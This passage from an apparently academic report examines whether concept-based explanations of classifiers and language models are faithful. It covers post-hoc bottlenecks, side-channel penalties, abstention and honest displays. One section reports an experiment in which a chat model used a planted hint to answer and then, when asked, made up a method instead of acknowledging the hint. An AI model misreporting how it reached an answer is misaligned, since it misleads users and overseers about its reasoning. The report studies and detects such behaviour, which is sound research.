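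Now suppose that 400 of the errors concern the 1,000 applicants who are self-employed. Their derivations are wrong 40 per cent of the time, while everyone else's are wrong in 100 of 9,000 cases, or 1.1 per cent. A lender that knows this has the knowledge of limits that Oh requires, and can use the derivations for employees and withhold them from the self-employed.

In a third case, all 500 errors involve women whom the direct head rejected because of a cue that correlates with sex, while their derivations give debt as the reason. If 2,500 applicants are women, one woman in five gets a false reason, and an auditor who reads the derivations finds no sign of discrimination. The explanations have the same effect as fairwashing, even though the lender never intended it.

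The defence therefore requires the lender to know where the derivations fail, and a high average success rate doesn't show that. For CLMN, comparing the two labels reveals only some of the failures, and nobody has published a test that finds the others.

### Concept names attached to a finished network

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model also adds explanations after training. The developer freezes a finished network, adds a layer that turns its internal representation into concept scores, and trains a new predictor that produces the official label from those scores. Unlike CLMN's concept head, this layer helps produce the label, but its scores may not measure the concepts they are named after.

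Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a model "faithful" if its concept scores match the true concepts on the images it has to classify. Their results therefore concern the meaning of the concepts, while faithfulness as used so far concerns how the model produced the label.

They first replaced the concept layer with random numbers. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs of 100 kinds of object, accuracy rose as they added random "concepts" and approached the accuracy of the network without a bottleneck. Models with real concept names did only slightly better than models of the same size with random concepts.

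Suppose a network represents a review by two numbers, *a* and *b*. A developer computes two scores from arbitrary formulas, 2*a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and names them "food" and "noise". If the scores are 11 and −2, adding them gives 3*a* = 9, so *a* is 3 and *b* is 5. The label predictor can therefore recover the whole representation from scores that have nothing to do with food or noise. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that this works exactly when the representation varies in only *m* independent directions and there are at least *m* random concepts.

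To measure the concepts directly, they used artificial images of objects with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They compared a predictor trained on the model's concept scores with one that applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into one of 36 classes. If each score measures the concept it is named after, the correct rule should work on the scores. All figures are percentages.

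| How the model learned its concepts | Concept values correct | Accuracy, trained predictor | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of images, correct labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Very different images, correct labels | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Same kind of images, a quarter of labels wrong at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Same kind of images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Same kind of images, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
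| Same kind of images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO are pretrained vision models that developers use to label concepts automatically. The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row, so developers could not have detected a problem from its accuracy. With Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule was barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right 3 per cent of the time. Grounding DINO's 85 per cent accuracy on concept values is probably misleading, because most concepts are absent from any one image, as in the bird photographs.

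The random errors did little harm because they cancelled out in training, but consistent errors would not. If a labelling model marks "boat" wherever there is water, the concept layer learns to detect water and displays it as "boat". CLMN could have the same problem, because ChatGPT labelled many of its concepts. If ChatGPT tended to mark the service as bad whenever a reviewer complained about the price, CLMN's service value would partly reflect price, and adding more reviews labelled the same way would not correct it.

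Schmalwasser and colleagues propose two warning signs. The first is whether a simple classifier can tell the images used to learn the concepts from the images in the task. This requires no concept labels for the task, and in their tests it correlated at above 0.9 with the errors in the concepts. The second is how strongly the labelling errors correlate with the network's internal values. This is less convincing as a way to choose a labelling model, because it ranks Grounding DINO as the best of the three, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 and 0.155), although the correct rule worked worst with Grounding DINO's labels.

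### Cues that a language model does not report

When a language model is asked why it gave an answer, its reply is also an explanation produced after the fact. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested such replies in a case where they knew what had caused the answer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, for particular prime numbers, from the 9,950th to the 9,999th, and confirmed that it didn't know them. They then asked again, including in the question a "top-secret shortcut" that contained the answer. This time the model answered correctly, so the hint must have made the difference.

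When Huang and colleagues asked the model afterwards whether it had used any shortcuts, it tended to make up a method. In one reply, it credited "some clever math and a dash of computational magic." They took ten replies for each number and had another language model judge whether each reply acknowledged the hint.

They compared these replies with a concept decoder, a second model that answers questions about the first. An encoder reads the first model's internal values while it processes the question and, for each piece of text, keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts. The decoder receives only those concepts and answers a question such as "Is the assistant using any shortcuts to get the answer?" The best version skipped the concepts and gave the decoder all the internal values, and it revealed the hint far more often than the model's own replies did. The version with 16 concepts,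 which a person could inspect, revealed the hint less often than the best version and began to work only with the most training.

The experiment has a clear cause and a direct comparison, but two things limit what we can conclude from it. Some of the decoder's answers mention that the model should pretend to have found the number itself, so the hint's wording may have encouraged the model to hide its use of the hint. The decoder also reads the model's internal values at the question, which contains the hint, so it may have detected that the hint was present without detecting that the model used it. Distinguishing these possibilities would require questions with hints that the model ignores.

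The experiment also concerns what a model says when asked later, not the reasoning it writes before answering. Li and colleagues' Concept Walk tested the influence of that reasoning by inserting mistakes into it. Huang and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025) and Turpin and colleagues (2023), who gave models hints or biased prompts and found that important information was missing from the written reasoning too.

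A concept decoder also explains a model from the outside, so it needs the same scrutiny as a surrogate. When the chat model refused harmful requests, its stated reason was usually the user's safety, while the decoder's explanations mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description referring to legal or formal contexts. That supports the claim that the chat model represents something legal, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't directly test why it refused.

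Their arithmetic example has better support. The chat model often claims that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked what else the model was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 per cent of the time. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 per cent of cases. Meng and colleagues (2024) had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error. The explanation that the model treated the numbers as dates is credible because of that intervention.

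### Whether people notice a wrong explanation

Users would provide some protection against false explanations if they could spot them. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, studied 33 people, mostly young adults from a university's pool of volunteers, who rated a simulated AI system for railway safety. In each of 60 trials, participants saw a photograph of a person near railway tracks and a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous", and said whether they agreed. They then saw five image snippets that supposedly showed what the system had recognised, and rated its performance from 0 to 100.

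Müller varied how well the snippets matched the photograph. If the photograph showed someone walking on the tracks, for example, a "wrong action" explanation showed people standing on them.

| Explanation | Action in the snippets | Position relative to the tracks | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Same | Same | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | Varied | Same | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | Consistently wrong | Same | 56.6 |
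| Wrong relation | Same | Varied | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | Varied | None shown | 31.9 |

Participants clearly penalised explanations that got the position wrong, and position matters most for danger. They didn't distinguish between a system that recognised "people on tracks" in general and one that consistently mistook walking for standing. Müller had expected them to prefer the more general system, because generalising suggests a better understanding of the scene. When participants described the snippets in their own words, nearly all mentioned the position, but only about a third to a half mentioned the action.

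Participants' ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on the explanation. When they agreed that a scene was dangerous, they gave the system 90.8 for a precise explanation and 44.3 for an irrelevant one, which matched only a detail such as clothing. When they disagreed with a verdict of "dangerous", they gave it only 40.7 even for a precise explanation, slightly less than for an irrelevant explanation of a verdict they agreed with.

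Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019) in which people reported about as much trust after explanations with no real content as after genuine ones. They also cite evidence that explanations made people rely too much on a system in some cases and less on it in others.

Müller's participants could compare the snippets with the photograph and notice when an explanation didn't fit the scene. They could not have noticed when an explanation fitted the scene but misdescribed the system, although the system was simulated, so there was nothing to misdescribe. CLMN's users would face this harder problem whenever a derivation fits the review but the direct head responded to "for the price".

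## Ways of handling labels the concepts cannot explain

Users cannot tell from a plausible derivation whether the direct head relied on it, so the system has to warn them. Under the argument for honest explanations, a warning is needed only when the two heads disagree. A designer can add that check and can also change how the model produces its labels so that fewer need a warning. The review of the harbour restaurant, whose view made up for its noise and prices, is a useful test of each approach.

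### Withholding the explanation

Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, built a model that explains a label only when it is confident about the concepts. One network predicts both the concepts and the label. A switch compares the highest concept probability with a threshold of 0.75. If the probability is above the threshold, a second network computes the final label from the concepts, and the user sees those concepts as the explanation. If it is below, the model uses the first network's label and the user sees no explanation.

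In CLMN, the direct head always produces the official label, whereas here the concepts produce it whenever the user sees them. Every explanation is therefore faithful from the concepts onward. The model also marks every label that has no explanation, as the definition of honesty requires.

Lockhart and colleagues tested the model on three image tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows something alive. The concepts were ten categories, such as "frog" and "truck", which fully determine the answer. The researchers then deleted a growing share of the concept labels from the training data. The table gives percentages for the "alive" task.

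| Concept labels missing | Accuracy, strict bottleneck | Accuracy, with abstention | Labels with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.6 | 96.4 | 65.3 |
| 25 | 87.6 | 95.9 | 42.3 |
| 50 | 84.3 | 95.6 | 11.0 |
| 75 | 50.4 | 95.5 | 0.5 |

An ordinary network scored 95.4 per cent. The model with abstention stays accurate because it increasingly behaves like that network. By the last row, it explains only one label in 200. On the other two tasks, it explained about 96 per cent of labels when no concept labels were missing and at most 0.2 per cent when three-quarters were missing.

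The remaining explanations were good. On the "alive" task, their F1 score for concepts was between 0.91 and 0.97, while the strict bottleneck's fell from 0.73 to 0.21. On handwritten digits, the score reached 1.0 with three-quarters of the labels missing, but that score is based on only about ten of the 10,000 test images.

The threshold may account for some of the lost coverage. If training treats deleted labels as "absent" and three-quarters of the labels are missing, a well-calibrated detector will give the correct category a probability of only about 0.25, even when the image is clear. A lower threshold might then restore many explanations.

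The switch also checks only the most probable concept. That works when exactly one of ten categories is true, but in a restaurant review, a probability of 0.95 for "food was good" would pass the test even if the model were completely uncertain about the noise. A designer would need to check every concept that affects the label.

A more serious limitation is that confidence in the concepts doesn't show that they are sufficient to determine the label. The harbour review describes the food, noise and price clearly, so the switch would use the label derived from the concepts. The user would get a faithful derivation of the wrong label, even though the first network might have predicted the right one. Comparing the two labels would have revealed the problem.

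### Flagging disagreement

In a two-headed model, this comparison takes almost no extra work. In the invented set of 10,000 reviews, a flag would also warn users that the label may be wrong, because the direct head is right on 80 per cent of the reviews where the heads agree but only 37 per cent of those where they disagree. If people correctly relabelled every flagged review, wrong labels would fall from 3,074 to 1,500, but they would have to read a quarter of the reviews.

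Using the concept head's label for flagged reviews would reduce accuracy, because that head is right on only 535 of them (21 per cent). Since a missing concept is only one possible cause of a disagreement, the flag should read "the listed concepts lead to a different label" rather than "the concepts cannot explain this label".

Flagging does not catch derivations that agree with the direct head for the wrong reason. Suppose testers rewrite a random sample of the 7,500 reviews where the heads agree, and the derivation correctly predicts the direct head's response in 90 per cent of cases. About 750 misleading derivations would then carry no flag. If the display also shows that the two labels agree, users may take this as confirmation of the derivation.

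Taking the official label from the concept head when the heads agree, and from the direct head otherwise, would not fix this, because the output is always the direct head's label. If someone corrects "noise" and the concept head's label flips, the heads now disagree, so the system still returns the direct head's label. Lockhart and colleagues' switch, by contrast, depends only on the concept probabilities, so a correction can change the official label.

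Training the heads to agree would reduce the number of flags, but it would not solve the problem either, because the concept head could learn to imitate the direct head through information hidden in its embeddings. To make the derivation more faithful, training has to change how the model produces the official label.

### Training against side-channel use

Debot and Marra do this with a penalty on the model's use of its side channel. During training, they penalise the difference between the label probabilities in default mode and in bottleneck mode, which disables the side channel. Written as a quantity to minimise, their objective is

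loss = −log *p*(correct label) + α × concept error + β × *D*,

where *D* is the distance between the two sets of probabilities and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The table compares two invented versions of a model on a positive review. It uses total variation distance for *D* and leaves out the concept error, which is the same for both.

| Version | Probability of "positive" | Same, without side channel | *D* | Loss, β = 0.5 | Loss, β = 2 |
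|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the side channel | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.02 |
| Relies mostly on concepts | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

The version that relies on the side channel has the lower loss when β is 0.5, but the other version does when β is 2, even though it assigns a lower probability to the correct answer.

Debot and Marra trained each design with 13 values of β from 0 to 5. They plotted accuracy against the independence score (the share of labels that stay the same without the side channel), keeping only models that no other model beat on both measures. The concepts don't fully determine the labels for the celebrity photographs, as they do for digit addition, so a designer has to choose a point on the curve between accuracy and independence.

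The clearest result comes from a model that predicts labels for those photographs with a weighted sum of the concepts and unnamed numbers. The most accurate version trained without the penalty reached 84.94 per cent accuracy, and the most accurate version trained with it reached 84.75. Debot and Marra compared the two versions' weights for predicting whether a person is young. Many of the ten largest weights belonged to unnamed numbers in the version trained without the penalty, while training with it gave large weights to named concepts such as grey hair and moved most of the total weight to the concepts. The version trained without the penalty evidently used the unnamed numbers far more than its accuracy required.

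Large weights on concepts don't prove that the concepts decide the label. The two accuracies also come from the most accurate model of each kind. Their difference shows that the penalty can lower accuracy by only 0.19 points, but removing the side channel completely could lower it much more.

The penalty counts everything that passes through the concept values as interpretable, so a model could lower it by leaking label information into those values. Debot and Marra prevent this by rounding each concept to yes or no and keeping the label error from changing the concept detector. CLMN does neither, so in CLMN the penalty might only move hidden information from the encoded text into the concept probabilities.

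Adjusting β cannot add a missing concept. The model would still mislabel the harbour restaurant under a strong penalty, and although a weak penalty could let it produce the right label, the explanation would still omit the reason. A designer could at least run the finished model on each new review with and without the side channel, and flag the reviews where the label changes.

### Limiting what the side channel can do

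In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) keep the side channel but restrict it. Their design, CREAM, gives each class one unnamed number, which can affect only that class. An expert specifies which concepts may influence which classes, and the network has no other connections between them. During training, they switch off the whole side channel at random, with probability 0.8 or 0.9 in their final models, so the label predictor has to learn to use the concepts well.

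CREAM was tested on images of ten kinds of garment, using eight concepts such as "clothes", "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts share one set of concepts, and sandals, sneakers and ankle boots share another. Each of the other four garments has its own set. The best possible rule over these concepts identifies those four correctly, plus one garment from each group of three, so its accuracy is 60 per cent when there are equal numbers of each garment.

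CREAM's accuracy was 57.10 per cent without a side channel and 92.43 per cent with one, close to an ordinary network's 92.70 per cent. After Kalampalikis and colleagues completed the list of concepts by adding three for seasons, the side channel barely changed accuracy, which was 92.31 per cent without it and 92.38 per cent with it.

To check that the model still relied on its concepts, they estimated how much the concepts and the side channel each reduced the prediction error. With the incomplete list, the concepts' share was 0.80, well above their target of 0.5. But the concepts single out the garment for only four of the ten kinds, so this share does not mean that they explain 80 per cent of the labels. For a T-shirt, the concepts narrow the options from ten to three, which greatly reduces the error, and the side channel determines which of the three the model predicts. The explanation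 "clothes, tops" does not show a user why the model answered "T-shirt" instead of "pullover", because it is equally true of a pullover.

In another test, they shuffled the side channel's values among the images. Accuracy fell by 35 percentage points, so at least 35 per cent of the predicted labels must have changed.

CREAM could still give an honest partial explanation, because the designer knows in advance which garments share the same concepts. The explanation could read, "The concepts narrow this to a T-shirt, pullover or shirt, and the final choice was based on unnamed features." This would be harder for a restaurant classifier, since nobody can list in advance every combination of concepts that leads to four stars.

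The design also depends on the expert's plan. On the bird photographs, CREAM got 86.85 per cent of concept values right, while a model that predicts the concepts one after another got 95.21 per cent. Kalampalikis and colleagues suggest that their plan may not have matched the real relationships between the concepts. On the celebrity photographs, Debot and Marra found that randomly switching off the side channel raised independence less than their penalty did.

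### Keeping the side channel separate from the concepts

Even a narrow side channel can repeat information that the concepts already contain, as when the unnamed number in the review model reflected the word "loud". Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, call this concept-residual overlap. They address it by penalising the mutual information between the concepts and the side channel during training.

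Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, had compared this penalty with methods that remove only correlation. Those methods can miss overlap between the concepts and the side channel. Suppose noise is −1, 0 or +1 equally often, and the side channel contains its square. The two have zero correlation, yet the side channel reveals whether the reviewer mentioned noise at all. Mutual information detects this overlap. To estimate mutual information, Zabounidis and colleagues train a small network to predict the side channel's content from the concepts, then compare its predictions for real pairs and mismatched ones.

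The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for models with an ordinary side channel and models trained with this penalty. "Wrong concepts" means the model received the concepts of another, randomly chosen image. The object photographs show 100 kinds of object, and the concepts are 20 broad categories, each containing five of those kinds.

| Data | Side channel | No change | Correct concepts | Wrong concepts | Random side channel |
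|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Ordinary | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| Objects | Penalised | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |
| Birds, majority-vote concepts | Ordinary | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| Birds, majority-vote concepts | Penalised | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| Birds, individual concepts | Ordinary | 76 | 77 | 74 | 2 |
| Birds, individual concepts | Penalised | 73 | 75 | 54 | 5 |
| Knee x-rays | Ordinary | 72 | 78 | 67 | 46 |
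| Knee x-rays | Penalised | 67 | 94 | 40 | 66 |

With an ordinary side channel, giving the model the wrong concepts lowered its accuracy on objects only from 60 to 59 per cent, while giving it the correct concepts raised accuracy to 72 per cent. A developer who tested only correct concepts would have concluded that the model used them. With the penalty, wrong concepts lowered accuracy to 8 per cent, so the label now depended heavily on the concepts.

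The penalty did not lower accuracy on objects, but lowered it by three points on birds and five on x-rays. *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* claims that the method no longer sacrifices accuracy on five datasets, including these. The penalty was least useful with the individual concept labels for birds, which are unreliable. There it made the model depend more on concepts that were often wrong, and accuracy was lower even after correction.

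Debot and Marra object that separating the side channel from the concepts doesn't limit how much the model uses it. The bird results support this objection. The majority-vote concepts determine the species, but randomising the penalised side channel still cut accuracy from 76 to 44 per cent. Separation can also do harm when the side channel chooses which rule to apply. If the concepts contain all the relevant information, a fully separate side channel has none to base that choice on.

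Separating the residual from the concepts also doesn't guarantee that corrections are safe. In the model Verghese and colleagues constructed, correcting the noise value made the model wrong about the view, even though the residual and the noise value already had zero mutual information. The two are statistically independent because a view is present half the time. In their 2023 experiments, Zabounidis and colleagues trained the label predictor on true concept values, which should discourage such an arrangement.

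With separation, the harbour restaurant's side channel would contain the view and nothing about noise, so the system could truthfully report that something outside the listed concepts raised the score. Otherwise, the "other information" might partly be the same complaint about noise. Espinosa Zarlenga's localisation condition for benign leakage serves a similar purpose.

### Reporting what the named concepts leave out

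A model can also report how much of each output did not come from its named concepts. The company Guide Labs designed its language model Steerling-8B to do this. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's own account, the score for each possible next word is an exact sum of the three parts described earlier:

score = contributions of known concepts + contributions of unknown concepts + residual.

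The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 that Guide Labs built by automatically tagging millions of documents. The model learns the unknown ones during training, so they have no names in advance. Users can strengthen or weaken a concept and see how the output changes.

Guide Labs claims that this approach has only small drawbacks. The concept layer makes up 4 per cent of the model's parameters. The company also trained smaller models with and without concepts, and reports a small loss in performance that did not grow with scale. In larger models, more of the prediction went through the concepts and less through the residual. The company also reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison is weaker evidence of how the concepts affect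 performance, because the models also differ in their data and training.

Under the company's definition, an inherently interpretable model's concepts must account for at least a chosen share of each prediction, and the model must report the residual. This is close to this report's definition of honesty, but a large share from the concepts can still be misleading. As an example, here are invented scores for a model choosing the next word of a restaurant review.

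| Source | "disappointing" | "delightful" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Unknown concepts | 1.2 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Residual | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Total | 3.7 | 3.5 | +0.2 |

Concepts supply 89 per cent of the score for "disappointing", but named concepts supply only 57 per cent. The named concepts contribute equally to the next most likely word, so they don't explain the choice between the two. A useful report would therefore separate named concepts from unnamed ones and compare the chosen word with the next most likely one.

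The names can also be incomplete. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its contribution to the score would be correct, but its name would describe only part of what it represents. The company does not claim that people can understand the whole model, and how the model detects its concepts remains opaque.

The same kind of sum would work well for the harbour review. If the listed concepts contributed −0.3 and everything else contributed +1.1, the total would be 0.8 and the label "positive". The system could then report that the listed concepts pointed to "negative" but other information outweighed them. This works only if the official label comes from a sum, which rules out CLMN's direct head because it has a nonlinear step.

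### A display for one review

A two-headed system could instead test each label before displaying an explanation. One simple test is to remove the words about a single topic and run both heads again. The shortened text usually still reads like a review, so the test avoids the unrealistic internal states that editing a concept value directly produces.

The following display is for the harbour review, with the weights from the first example and invented probabilities for the direct head.

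| Part of the display | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Official label | Positive (probability 0.74) |
| Derivation | Food +1.0, service 0, noise −0.5, price −0.8; total −0.3, so "negative" |
| Do the labels agree? | No |
| Test: remove the words about noise | Official label stays positive (0.80) |
| Test: remove the sentence about the view | Official label becomes negative (0.30) |
| Explanation | No concept explanation applies to this label. The listed concepts lead to "negative". The official label depends on the sentence about the view. |

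The last row should appear in words next to the official label. Müller's participants judged a system mainly by whether they agreed with its verdict, so a user who agrees with "positive" may not notice that the sum below it is negative. The statement about the view is useful even though "view" is not one of the concepts, because it comes from a test of the direct head.

Now suppose the reviewer had left out the sentence about the view. The official label and the derivation's label are both negative, so a system that only checked whether they agree would present the derivation as the reason for the official label. But the direct head may be responding to the phrase "for the price", as in the earlier rewriting test. In that case, changing the phrase to "given the bill" flips the official label even though no concept has changed. Removing the whole complaint about price would not have revealed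 this, because it would have removed the phrase along with the complaint.

The display should then show, "No concept explanation applies to this label. The labels agree, but the official label depends on the phrase 'for the price'." The system can give this warning only if someone thought to test that phrase. When the tests find no problem, the display should list what the tests changed, so that users don't mistake a few successful tests for proof that the derivation is the reason for the official label.
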